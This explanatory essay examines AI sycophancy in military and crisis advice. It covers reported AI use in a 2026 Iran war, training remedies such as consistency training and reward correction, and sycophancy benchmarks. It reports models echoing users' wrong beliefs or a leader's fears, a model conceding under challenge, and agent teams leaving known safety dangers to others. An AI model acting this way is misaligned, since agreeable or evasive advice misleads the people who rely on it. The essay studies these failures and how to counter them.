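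Researchers would also have to repeat each question many times. In the tests by Jensen and colleagues, models gave the same answer in all five runs of an escalation question only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. If a model recommended a nuclear threat in 20% of runs whatever the leader believed, and researchers asked it once as a frightened leader and once as a calm one, its two answers would differ 32% of the time by chance. In half of those cases, it would recommend the threat only to the frightened leader, and so would appear to be confirming the leader's fear.

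## AI advice in the 2026 Iran war, and warnings from China and the United States

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces had a language model in their planning software. Within about a month, commentators claimed that agreeable AI had led Washington to expect a quick victory. There is good public evidence that AI helped choose targets, but none showing what any model told the people who decided to go to war.

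### Targets, assessments and simulations

The main system was the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project to find militant hideouts in drone footage. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven now combines radar signals, satellite images, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. It also suggests which unit should strike a target, and with what weapons.

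Anthropic's model Claude became part of Maven in late 2024. Klare reports that commanders could use the combined system to list targets by type, rank them by importance and draw up a new list within minutes of a strike. The White House said American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, confirmed that his staff used AI tools to sift data. The moderator of the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the Iran War* notes that Cooper also said humans make the final decision on each strike.

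Claude's other work is much less clear. The Wall Street Journal reported that Central Command used it for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios" (quoted in Olson (2026), *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*). Two days before the war, Anthropic's chief executive had written in general terms that national security agencies used Claude for intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation (Amodei (2026), *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). But the details are not public (The Soufan Center (2026), *AI Integration in Operation Epic Fury and Cascading Effects*). An "intelligence assessment" could be a summary of reports on one radar station or a forecast of whether the government in Tehran would fall, and a "battle scenario" could cover one raid or the whole war.

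The day before the attack, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. The order allowed six months to phase them out. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) reports that on 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies to put advanced AI on its classified networks, partly to "augment warfighter decision-making". The risk of agreeable advice therefore does not depend on one company's model.

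In the war's most notorious error, an American missile hit a primary school in Minab on the first day, killing more than 170 people, most of them children. According to Klare, a preliminary military assessment found that American maps still showed the site as part of a military base. Klare adds that the school was on an AI-generated target list. Jack Shanahan, who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, thought it more likely that the site came from an existing database and that people had failed to catch the mistake, but he said he had few facts. On either account the data were out of date regardless of what a commander believed about Iran, so the error probably had nothing to do with sycophancy.

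Automation bias is a more plausible contributor. The US military struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to a Washington Post figure cited in The Conversation's *US military leans into AI for attack on Iran*. One officer checking all those targets in a day, without a break, would have had less than 90 seconds for each. Reviewers may have had longer, since many officers could share the work and staff choose some targets well before a war.

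### The people who predicted a quick victory

The decision to attack is much better documented than the simulations are. On 11 February, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told Trump in the White House Situation Room that Iran was ripe for regime change, according to The Irish Times' *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026). According to Ara's *I think we have to do it*, the Israeli team also predicted that within weeks Iran would be too weak to block the Strait of Hormuz, the Gulf's main oil route, and that it would not retaliate against American interests in neighbouring countries. Iran went on to block the strait and retaliate against those interests.

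American intelligence judged that killing Iran's supreme leader and crippling its forces was feasible, but that regime change was unrealistic. The day after Netanyahu's presentation, CIA director John Ratcliffe called the regime-change forecast "farcical", according to The Times of Israel's *'Trump's hawkish thinking aligned with Netanyahu's'*. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, set out the risks without recommending for or against. Vice President JD Vance opposed a full-scale war. Most of the other sceptics deferred to Trump's confidence that the war would be short and decisive.

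Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission* calls this "permission capture". Rigorous intelligence was available, but Trump preferred voices that made action sound easy. This was not selective reporting, and giving him the rest of the file would have changed little if he had already been given its main conclusions.

Just Security does not mention AI in its account of the decision. That is only weak evidence that AI played no part, because a reporter may not know what software helped to write a briefing. A stronger reason to doubt AI's influence is that Netanyahu's team made the optimistic forecasts in person to a president already inclined to believe them, so there is little need for a sycophantic model to explain his optimism.

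### Where the claim about sycophancy came from

Mohammed Omar's *Was the Iran War caused by AI psychosis?*, published on the website House of Saud in late March 2026, set off much of the discussion. It opens by stating that AI simulations "projected rapid regime collapse" and that logistics models forecast that the Strait of Hormuz would be secured within 12 hours. The opening cites no source for either forecast. The Wall Street Journal's report supports the claim that there were simulations, but public accounts of that report describe a task without giving any results.

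Other writers then treated the forecasts as established. The French blogger François Vadrot builds on Omar's article to argue that American AI turns fragile hypotheses into certainties, but he adds no new evidence about what the models produced. He repeats the article's example of Millennium Challenge 2002, a Pentagon war game in which a retired general, playing an enemy much like Iran, sank sixteen American ships in the opening hours. The Pentagon stopped the game and reran it with a scripted American victory, which suggests that an organisation that wants a reassuring simulation can get one without a language model.

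The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was more open about guessing. He called his article, *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations*, a "hot take" and started from a remark overheard from a diplomat, who said the United States had "presumably" used AI in its strategy. Sycophancy was the last of three reasons he gave for why AI might do badly at strategy, and as evidence he offered that it was "not altogether difficult to imagine" Pentagon leaders succumbing to it.

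A reader's comment on that article gives a counterexample. The reader reports asking DeepSeek, a Chinese model, just before the war how likely the United States was to replace Iran's government with one it could tolerate. The answer was "basically zero". This is one unverified anecdote about a model that the Pentagon probably wasn't consulting, but it suggests that optimism was not inevitable and that much would have depended on how an official phrased the question.

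Srivatsan, a retired Indian naval commander, makes the most specific claims in *Algorithmic Doctrinal Reinforcement* (2026). The article says that American and Israeli decision-support tools favoured scenarios of "contained escalation", labelled the alternatives "low confidence" and relegated them to annexes. Srivatsan cites only a Cato Institute blog post, *A Strategic Failure in Iran*, for this. A strategic failure is evidence that somebody misjudged Iran, but not of how the tools ranked or presented the scenarios.

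Srivatsan's claim that AI systems suggested about 42 targets an hour at Central Command also looks doubtful. The 1,000 targets struck on the first day average about 42 an hour, so the figure may be the rate of strikes. Srivatsan also writes that AI played down the closure of the Strait of Hormuz in briefings, whereas Just Security reports that the intelligence agencies warned about the strait. Both could be true if military planners and intelligence analysts used different systems, but the warning did reach the administration.

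The mechanism is still worth taking seriously. Suppose a system lists ten ways a war could go and gives three of them a combined probability of 65% and the other seven 5% each. A briefing limited to the three most likely outcomes would leave out 35% of the probability, even though each omitted outcome looks safe to ignore on its own. Sycophancy would make this worse if the system also ranked outcomes by how well they fitted the commander's plan.

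None of these commentators shows what any model told a decision-maker. Their main evidence is that the war went worse than its supporters expected. That could have happened whether the optimism came from a model, a foreign leader or the president, so it is little evidence that AI was to blame. Leaders also misjudged wars long before AI existed. The failure to foresee the scale of Iran's retaliation does not need a special explanation either, since an article by the Council on Foreign Relations agrees with Trump that nobody had expected attacks of such speed and intensity.

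Better evidence might exist in classified files. Investigators would need the prompts that officials wrote, the answers they received and the briefings that used those answers. They would also have to ask the AI the same questions without the officials' opinions, to see whether it had repeated those opinions or tended to answer that way anyway.

### Hope as well as fear

These writers describe an error of excessive optimism, which is closer to the American complacency of 1984 than to the fear behind RYAN.

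Fear may have influenced the decision too. New Lines Magazine's *Target Trump* raises the question of whether the president's belief that Iran's supreme leader wanted to kill him contributed to it. The Justice Department had released details of two Iranian plots. According to Ara, Netanyahu's team also argued that not acting was riskier than war.

Hope and fear are most dangerous together when a leader is deciding whether to strike first. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an enemy attack that would do 100 units of harm, so the expected harm from waiting is 10. A successful first strike would remove the threat, but there is a 50% chance that it would fail and do 40 units of harm. The expected harm from striking is therefore 20, and the leader should wait. An advisor who echoes only the leader's fear might raise the estimated chance of attack to 15%, and one who echoes only the leader's hope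 might lower the estimated chance of failure to 35%. Neither change alone would justify a strike. An advisor who does both raises the expected harm from waiting to 15 and lowers that from striking to 14, so the leader attacks, even though the two estimates moved by only 5 and 15 percentage points.

### The warnings and their grounds

On 9 June 2026, PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, called AI sycophancy a "severe threat" to the armed forces. According to *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026), the newspaper argued that models that cater to their users could distort assessments and ignore alternatives, reinforcing commanders' prejudices and validating choices they had already made. It thought this would make miscalculation more likely as AI spread into command, intelligence and war games. The newspaper based its argument on how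 developers train models, and Liu reports no case in which a model had misled a Chinese commander.

PLA Daily was not asking the military to give up AI. In April, a Chinese military commentary had called adopting it "inevitable", according to a news report reposted in *China's military mouthpiece said AI-driven warfare was at a "turning point"* (Loosley, 2026). PLA Daily has promised for years that AI will not replace commanders. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) doubts that the newspaper can keep that promise.

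American writers have raised similar concerns. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) imagines an AI adviser in a National Security Council meeting and considers its effects on speed, perception and groupthink. In the TIME essay *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo (2026) warns that AI could amplify leaders' biases by "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis". A president may suspect an aide of agreeing to win a promotion, but has no such reason to suspect software. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues support the point about authority, since participants called agreeable models "objective", though they were volunteers rather than national leaders.

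In March 2026, Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* quoted officials who were concerned about human judgment more generally. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's work on modernising its forces, wanted officers to be able to criticise what AI gives them and not be "fooled by a sort of false presentation of things". A former senior American military official suggested that the rush to deploy models might have left no time for safeguards.

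Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Defense One that rewriting by a language model "washes away signals about who the author is". Analysts use those signals to judge a report. If a model gives every cable the same smooth prose, they will find it harder to tell a habitual alarmist from an officer who rarely raises the alarm.

An Anthropic official told Defense One that the company had not validated Claude for compiling target lists and could not see how the military was using it. The company learned only afterwards that officers had used Claude to plan the January raid that captured Venezuela's president. A developer that doesn't know what a general asks its model cannot test whether the model defers to the general's opinion. Shanahan wanted independent testing before any use in combat and was not convinced that it was happening. These are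 the best-founded warnings from the spring of 2026 because they describe a gap in testing and don't depend on guesses about who misled whom.

### Are autocrats more exposed?

*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022), published shortly before the release of ChatGPT, argued that AI would distort decisions most in autocracies. Every government risks feeding its own assumptions into a system and getting them back as findings, but autocracies are less likely to notice the error because they suppress the elections, free press and open criticism that help democracies correct it.

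RYAN fits this argument well, but the complacent American estimates of 1984 came from a democracy with a free press. The Iran war is a harder test because the correction was available. Ratcliffe could call a forecast farcical in front of his colleagues and keep his job, yet Trump still chose war 17 days after hearing Netanyahu's case. An open system makes it more likely that contrary evidence exists and that someone will voice it, but it cannot make a leader take that evidence seriously. Three weeks into the war, Treverton wrote in *How the National Security Council typically functions* that the intelligence community had seemingly been sidelined.

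Timing also limits the democratic advantage. Voters and newspapers can punish a bad decision, but democracies and autocracies both plan surprise attacks in secret, so most public criticism comes after the first strike. In this case, leaked assessments soon contradicted the Pentagon's daily claims of success, and within months reporters had reconstructed the meetings. Citizens of an autocracy might not have learned about the assessments or the meetings. Farrell and colleagues are therefore more convincing about errors that last for years than about decisions made in days or minutes.

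The difference can also shrink. Just Security describes American intelligence agencies facing staff cuts, removals of leaders and pressure to affirm the president's views. If those agencies stop producing unwelcome assessments, a democratic leader using an AI model that tends to confirm their views will have little else to check its advice against.

In principle, a language model could help an autocrat more than a democratic leader, because it has no career to lose and could report what no officer dares to. But subordinates would choose its training, its instructions and the files it reads. If they are afraid to contradict the leader, they are unlikely to set up a model that will. PLA Daily's warning shows that an autocracy's officers can discuss the danger in general, but it is much weaker evidence that one of them could tell a particular commander that the model had only agreed with him.

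## Training an advisor to report contrary evidence

PLA Daily traced the danger of agreeable AI to how developers train models, and training is also the obvious place to fix it. Developers can change the examples a model learns from, the reward it is trained to maximise, or its internal activity while it answers. Researchers have mostly tested these remedies on quiz questions and personal advice, where answers are far easier to mark than a judgment about a rival's plans.

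### How a reward for agreement changes the best answer

Suppose an advisory model puts the chance of attack at 20% and the leader has said 80%. The developers score each forecast by its squared error, which is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for an attack, 0 for none). If the 20% estimate is sound and the advisor reports r, the expected error is

0.2 × (1 − r)² + 0.8 × r² = (r − 0.2)² + 0.16

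This is smallest when r is 0.2, so the advisor does best by reporting its own estimate. Now suppose that training adds a penalty for squared distance from the leader's view, weighted at half. The advisor then does best by minimising

(r − 0.2)² + ½ × (r − 0.8)²

and the minimum is at 40%. The report has moved a third of the way toward the leader. A weight of only a tenth would still raise it to about 25%. With the weight at half, a leader who had said 5% would get a report of 15% from the same file.

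A leader who knew the weight could recover the honest estimate by multiplying the 40% by 1.5 and subtracting half of the 80%, which gives 20%. But the weight usually comes from preference training, in which raters slightly favour agreement, so neither the developer nor the leader knows how large it is.

### Why past crises make poor training data

Removing the penalty leaves a second problem, because squared error can only be calculated from outcomes and crises are rare. If attacks follow 20% of the time, an advisor that reports 20% has an average squared error only 0.04 lower than one that reports 40%. Over five such crises, the one reporting 40% would still score better about a quarter of the time by luck. It would take roughly 64 crises for the average gap to reach twice its standard error.

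A deterred attack also looks like a false alarm. Suppose a rival plans to attack in 40% of crises of a certain kind, but half of those plans collapse because a warning put the defenders on alert. Attacks then occur in only 20% of these crises, so an advisor trained on outcomes would learn to report 20%. A leader who saw that figure and skipped the alert would face a 40% chance of attack.

Punishing missed attacks more heavily than false alarms rewards an advisor for overstating the chance of an attack. If a miss counted fifty times as much, an advisor that estimated a 20% chance would score best by reporting 93%. The harm of a miss should be given as a number separate from the probability, as the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board recommended for American estimates.

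Smaller events provide more data. An advisor could forecast whether a particular division will still be on alert on Friday, and developers could score hundreds of such forecasts a year. The advisor would learn something about how armies behave, but perhaps not much about intentions. It could learn to predict the number of cars in the White House parking lot very well and still rely on RYAN's premise that a stronger America would attack.

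### Examples in which the user's opinion does not help

Most published methods use questions with known answers, so they don't have to judge advice by its outcome. In 2023 Jerry Wei and colleagues trained models on synthetic examples in which a claim's truth had nothing to do with whether the user believed it. Repeating the user's opinion doesn't help a model answer these examples correctly, so it has to learn to evaluate the claim.

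The training examples need to include users who are right. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) describes training data with two examples for each trivia question. In one, the user believes a wrong answer and the preferred reply corrects it. In the other, the user believes the right answer and the preferred reply agrees. Without the second kind, a model could do well in training by always disagreeing.

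Training an advisor only on cases in which the leader was right is just as harmful. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) created sycophantic models for an experiment by training them on arithmetic problems in which the user's proposed answer was always correct. The models then confirmed wrong answers as well. A government could make this mistake by training an advisor on old files chosen because the leader had turned out to be right.

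Deleting bad examples is less promising than adding good ones. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) traced sycophancy through the training data of OLMo 3, an open model. The individual examples looked neutral, and filters could not reduce sycophancy without discarding a large part of the data. The trained model's sycophancy depended strongly on the sycophancy of the models that generated the data, so a developer may do better to choose those models carefully.

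### The same answer with and without the opinion

An ambiguous intelligence file may have no known answer to train on, but consistency training does not need one. It teaches a model to respond to a question that contains the user's opinion as it would have if the opinion had been left out.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) tests two versions of consistency training. In the first, the model answers a plain question and is then trained to give the same answer when the user adds a preference for a wrong option. The second trains the model so that its internal activity when the user adds that preference resembles its activity on the plain question. The table shows how often the models avoided the user's wrong answer on multiple-choice questions.

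| Model | Before training | Trained on its own answers | Trained on internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

The training did little harm to general knowledge. Gemini's accuracy on questions without an opinion fell from 90.3% to 89.1% with the first method and 87.8% with the second, while both Gemma models improved slightly. Using fresh answers mattered a great deal, because when Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on answers from a much older model, its accuracy fell to 66.4% and it became more sycophantic than before.

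The training method that best suits a crisis advisor teaches it to keep its estimates the same after hearing a leader's view. A developer could record the model's estimates on hundreds of ambiguous files, then train it to give the same estimates after a frightened or a confident leader has spoken. The model would then echo the leader's view less, but the training would not correct any bias in the model's original estimates, because it teaches the model to reproduce them.

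Consistency training can also backfire. When Africa and Mani applied the same two methods to models they had already made sycophantic, agreement with wrong answers rose by an average of 10 and 18.8 percentage points. The models' answers to plain questions often already contained the fault, so training copied it. The risk was much smaller in models that had been through ordinary instruction training. Across the methods tested on Llama 3.1, consistency training raised sycophancy by about 20 points in the basic versions but had almost no average effect in the instruction-trained ones.

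### Correcting the reward

Developers can also tell raters to judge answers by the evidence, not by whether they would please the user. These instructions would have to remove nearly all of the raters' preference for agreement. In the earlier example of preference training, raters chose the agreeing answer 55% of the time, and strong training raised the model's rate of agreement from 20% to 65%. If new instructions cut the raters' 55% to 51%, the same training would still raise the model's rate from 20% to 27%.

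In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira and colleagues correct the reward without changing the raters. They derive the smallest correction that stops training from making a model agree with false beliefs more often, which is a penalty on answers that endorse the user's view. In the example, agreeing answers scored about 0.2 too high, so subtracting 0.2 from their scores would keep the model's rate of agreement at its original 20%.

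The penalty would not remove agreement already present before training. It also requires someone to know which of the users' beliefs are false, and during a crisis nobody can tell whether a leader's fear of attack is false. Penalizing all agreement would remove that requirement but would punish the advisor for confirming a fear that the evidence supports.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling a model, through a label in the prompt, how much reward it will get for agreeing with the user. In its design, the model checks a user's answers to one-digit additions, a convenient test because the correct answers are never in doubt. Training uses only moderate and high rewards. The researchers then set the label to zero, hoping the model has learned the pattern well enough to stop agreeing just for the sake of agreeing.

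### Editing the model's internal activity

Some methods change the model while it answers. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found that a small set of attention heads, the components that carry information between words, picks up the user's opinion early in processing. Switching those heads off substantially reduced sycophancy and left factual accuracy largely intact. This is compatible with the late takeover that Wang and colleagues observed, if the opinion enters early but doesn't determine the answer until later.

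Pushback that gave no reasons, such as "Are you sure?", worked through a different set of attention heads. An edit that keeps an advisor from deferring to a leader's opening statement may therefore fail when the leader keeps objecting.

Vennemeyer and colleagues steered a model along an internal direction, which appears to be a more selective method. Their main test made the model more sycophantic, because it started with almost no false agreement to remove. The test is therefore weaker evidence that a developer could remove sycophancy as selectively as they could add it.

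### What automated researchers achieved

AI agents did most of the work in the most extensive search for a remedy. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 invent, train and test methods against ten failures, including sycophancy, in small open models. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and the agents could not copy answers from a stronger model.

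The sycophancy experiments used Qwen3.5-2B, and their results varied considerably with the choice of method. The percentages are the share of the gap to a perfect score that the best method closed.

| What the agents could use | Distance closed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on any examples they could construct | 4.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on public data | 6.0% |
| Fine-tuning plus imitation of a frozen copy of the model | 18.7% |
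| Any method | 26.4% |

In the winning method, the agents steered a copy of the model away from sycophancy and then trained the original to imitate that copy, which made the edit permanent. Better examples alone achieved very little, at least in a model this small.

The 26.4% is a geometric mean over three tests. The method closed 67.7% of the distance on feedback about users' work and 33.3% on judgments of personal conflicts, which implies only about 8% on the third test. That test measures whether a user's stated belief changes the answer to a factual question, so it is the closest of the three to a leader telling an advisor that an attack is coming.

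The training also made the models worse at following detailed instructions in all ten projects, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check for lost ability could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. The training would not be worthwhile if it made an advisor follow instructions so poorly that it failed to list all ten indicators.

The methods carried over to tests that the agents had not seen and to larger models. On the seven failures for which 28 experienced researchers had proposed ideas, the agents' best methods beat the best human ones, although the researchers could not revise theirs after seeing results. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote about 2,400 training examples for an early version of Opus 4.8, which then scored 65% on a combined measure of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. Cheap automated work of this kind may soon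 be routine, but it can only improve behavior that people already know how to measure.

### When the leader is right to be afraid

A model trained to disagree will mislead a leader whose fear is justified. In the scoring example, this would happen if a developer overreacted to sycophancy and turned the penalty for distance from the leader's view into a bonus of the same size.

| Advisor's estimate | Leader's view | Report with agreement rewarded | Report with neither rewarded | Report with disagreement rewarded |
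|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| 60% | 80% | 67% | 60% | 40% |
| 20% | 5% | 15% | 20% | 35% |

In the second row, an attack is more likely than not, but the contrary advisor reports that it probably won't happen. In the third row, it frightens a leader who was too calm, but more than the evidence warrants. Its answers depend on the leader's opinion as much as a flatterer's do.

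Training should aim to make the advisor independent of the leader's view, not opposed to it, so the developer should reward neither agreement nor disagreement. This is a sound reply to the objection, but that independence has proved hard to achieve.

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how often four small models abandoned a correct answer because the user insisted on another, and how often they corrected a wrong answer when given real evidence. They then trained the models to resist pressure. On one set of fact-checking questions, the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B gave way to pressure fell by 33 percentage points, but the rate at which it corrected itself when shown a reference note fell by 54.

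Training on both skills together helped, but in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, the two skills still did not both improve. Qwen3 8B, which already resisted pressure fairly well before training, was the hardest to improve. Training it only to resist pressure made it give way more often on all four question sets.

Ma and colleagues think the trade-off arises because the two behaviours rely on many of the same mechanisms inside the model. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) cites an analysis in which steering against sycophancy also suppressed agreement with users who were right. These results are hard to reconcile with the clean separation that Vennemeyer and colleagues found. The results may differ because Vennemeyer and colleagues tested claims that the model could already judge correctly, while Ma and colleagues tested whether it could learn that it was wrong, which an advisor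 in a crisis will often have to do.

Some fixes take more care to avoid teaching a model to contradict by reflex. One of the automated researchers studied by Chen and colleagues worked on deception, a related failure, and trained a model on pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a planted statement was true. The model had to correct the false statement and accept the true one, so a reflex to contradict would have failed half the time. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested for the reflex directly, using 1,000 questions that a model had first answered wrongly. A user then hesitantly offered the right answer. Models trained with the paper's method, which targets the reasoning before the answer, accepted between 65% and 80% of these corrections, depending on the model. Simply training models to be sceptical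 made them reject true information.

Giving the model space to reason may also help. *Room to Reconsider* found that the trade-off depends on how much a model can write before it answers, and that even an uninformative challenge can prompt useful self-correction if the model has room to think. A leader who demands a one-word answer in a crisis may prevent that self-correction.

The easiest remedy is a written instruction. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira and colleagues told models to treat the user's claims as "hypotheses to evaluate, not as instructions to agree". But such instructions also made models less responsive to reliable corrections.

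### Critics and debates

If a government cannot trust one advisor to stay independent, it could assign another to disagree. In Small Wars Journal's *The Case for Engineering an AI Partner for Intellectual Honesty* (2026), Forrest Woolley and Richard McConnell of the US Army Command and General Staff College propose an AI "Chief Skeptic". It would list several explanations for a rival's actions and check each piece of evidence against all of them, a method that the CIA's Richards Heuer developed for analysts. It would also reject vague phrases such as "we feel strongly" and require a probability instead.

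The method is sound. Checking evidence against every explanation helps estimate the likelihood ratio, which the KGB failed to do when it interpreted the American build-up. But the article doesn't test the method. It describes how the sceptic might have intervened in famous failures such as the Bay of Pigs and the Challenger disaster, in which people doubted too little. In Cuba in 1962, analysts were already too sceptical of the refugees, and an advisor who demanded proof of the missiles might have made that worse.

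Assigned criticism is also weak because everyone knows it was assigned. If a critic objects to every plan, its objection is no evidence that a particular plan is bad. In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups that included a sincere dissenter with groups in which someone played devil's advocate. Sincere dissent led members to produce more and better ideas. Role-played dissent may also have made people bolster the view they already held. A leader could similarly hear the Chief Skeptic out, answer its points and come away more confident.

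It is unclear whether a leader would see any model's dissent as sincere. The closest thing to sincere dissent may be a different estimate that the model reached before anyone told it to object.

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, the debaters had read a story that the judges had not. Human judges answered questions about the story correctly 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. But the story contained the right answer and the debaters could quote it, whereas debaters in a crisis could not quote the rival's secret orders. A debate also gives both sides equal space, even if the evidence supports only a 2% chance of attack, and the judge would be a leader who has already put the chance at 80%.

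Letting models check one another's work is less adversarial, but the evidence on this approach is discouraging. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had teams of nine agents build software for another warning problem, detecting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. A missed case was fatal, each treatment cost $4,000, and no system could both catch 95% of cases and stay within budget. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught by the teams' software was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by a single agent's software. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close such gaps, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

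Agents in teams tested the finished system less often, and when they found a danger they were more likely to leave it to someone else. The most effective remedy was to make one agent the safety lead, with authority to change anybody's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the task.

None of these agents had to contradict a leader, and all of them ran on models from one company. The better teams also caught more cases largely by treating more patients, which in a military warning system would mean more alarms. The finding about responsibility probably still applies to crisis advisors. If any of nine agents could mention the six quiet indicators, perhaps none will, so one agent should be responsible for making sure the leader sees them.

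### An advisor that never hears the leader's view

A second model that has not been given the leader's view cannot echo it. If the leader's usual advisor puts the chance of the feared event at 40% and the second model, working from the same file, puts it at 20%, the gap is a reason to check what information the first model had that the second did not. If the only extra information is that the leader is worried, the 20% is the better estimate. This arrangement needs no new training, and the second model's dissent is not role-played, because nobody asked it to disagree.

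Deleting the words "I believe" is not enough to hide the leader's view. A question about how to respond to the coming attack also reveals it, as do saved notes from earlier conversations or a file that contains only alarms. Someone other than the leader would have to write the question, clear the notes and send all ten indicators. Even then, the second model could still have the same bias as the first.

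The leader may also know something that matters, and staff can pass that on without the leader's opinion. The results of Ma and colleagues suggest that this would work better. Before any special training, their models corrected 54% to 64% of their wrong answers when given a reference note, but only 40% to 56% when the same note was presented as the user's own claim. If the leader has read a cable that the model has not, staff should add the cable to the file and leave out the leader's interpretation.

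## Testing an advisor before a crisis

Whichever remedy a government chooses, it has to test before a crisis whether its advisor still follows the leader's view. Existing tests cover only part of this.

### What existing tests measure

*PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) asked 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions twice, once plainly and once with a supposed expert confidently endorsing a wrong option. GPT-5 chose the expert's option 4% of the time, and a small, older Qwen model chose it 94% of the time.

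GPT-5 gave the expert's wrong answer 47 times, but on 35 of those questions it had given the same answer when asked without the expert's claim. The claim therefore seems to have changed only 12 answers.

The expert in PARROT is always wrong, so a model that rejected everything experts said would look perfectly resistant. The test's questions also have definite answers. GPT-5 followed the expert on 9% of questions about obscure world facts but on none about elementary mathematics, and questions about a rival's intentions are more like those about obscure facts.

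SycEval, a 2025 test by Aaron Fanous and colleagues, challenges a model's answers to mathematical and medical questions. According to Celebi and colleagues' summary, the test found sycophancy in about 58% of cases, but most of the changes were from a wrong answer to a right one. Testers must know the right answer to distinguish these corrections from changes that introduce an error. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of 1.2 million medical trials, distinguishes between a false claim in the user's opening question and pushback after a correct answer.

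The most relevant test of whether models accept a user's premises is *ELEPHANT* (2025), which uses requests for personal advice. The models accepted the user's framing in 90% of responses. They also offered emotional validation in 76% of cases, compared with 22% for people, and *ELEPHANT* counts this as a form of sycophancy. Counting validation as sycophancy is a poor rule for testing a crisis advisor, because the advisor could tell a president that the worry is understandable and still report a 2% chance of attack.

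A newer part of ELEPHANT gives a model the same quarrel from each person's side and checks whether it supports both people. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) uses 1,000 such pairs. Comparing the two answers is enough to show the inconsistency, even if nobody knows who was right.

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight recent models in longer conversations. Another model played a user who pressed for a favoured answer over five messages and adapted to each reply. Failure rates in the 390 conversations designed to provoke sycophancy ranged from 26% (Grok 4.6) to 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash). About 94% of the failures came after the first reply, so a one-reply test would have missed nearly all of them. The rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and, where they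 could, kept one that a model had failed.

FIGS also checks whether a model weighs evidence unevenly, which is close to selective reporting. On average, the models did so in 18% of the conversations. Telling Gemini to put accuracy first cut its overall failure rate from 64% to 7%, but in conversations designed to test sympathy, it mishandled the user's feelings 42% of the time, up from 5%. A leader might stop consulting an advisor like that. The scenarios concern everyday matters such as work, health and family, so the results don't show how the models would handle an intelligence file.

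Benchmarks of foreign-policy decisions don't test whether a model confirms a leader's fears. For *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 scenarios and swapped the countries in them to produce 66,473 questions. The models often recommended less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. This shows the models' own leanings, but no leader in the scenarios expresses a view that a model could echo.

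The test most like an advisor's job is MilBench, which the US Army War College ran in February and March 2026. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) describes how faculty gave ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2 the oral examination that senior officers take. All four passed, and Claude earned the highest marks. The examiners asked unscripted follow-up questions and noticed that every model backed down when challenged, including Claude, which answered one challenge with "Of course. You're right."

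That challenge concerned a planning error, so Claude may have been correct to concede. The grades could not show whether it was, because the rubric covers course concepts, strategic thinking and communication but has no separate mark for defending a sound position. The pilot was also small, and its eight examiners knew they were questioning an AI.

### One file, three leaders

In a *paired-stance test*, the tester gives a model the same evidence twice, reversing the user's stated belief the second time, and compares the answers. The version below adds a third case in which the leader states no belief, as in the experiment missing from the crisis studies. It is an illustration with entirely invented results.

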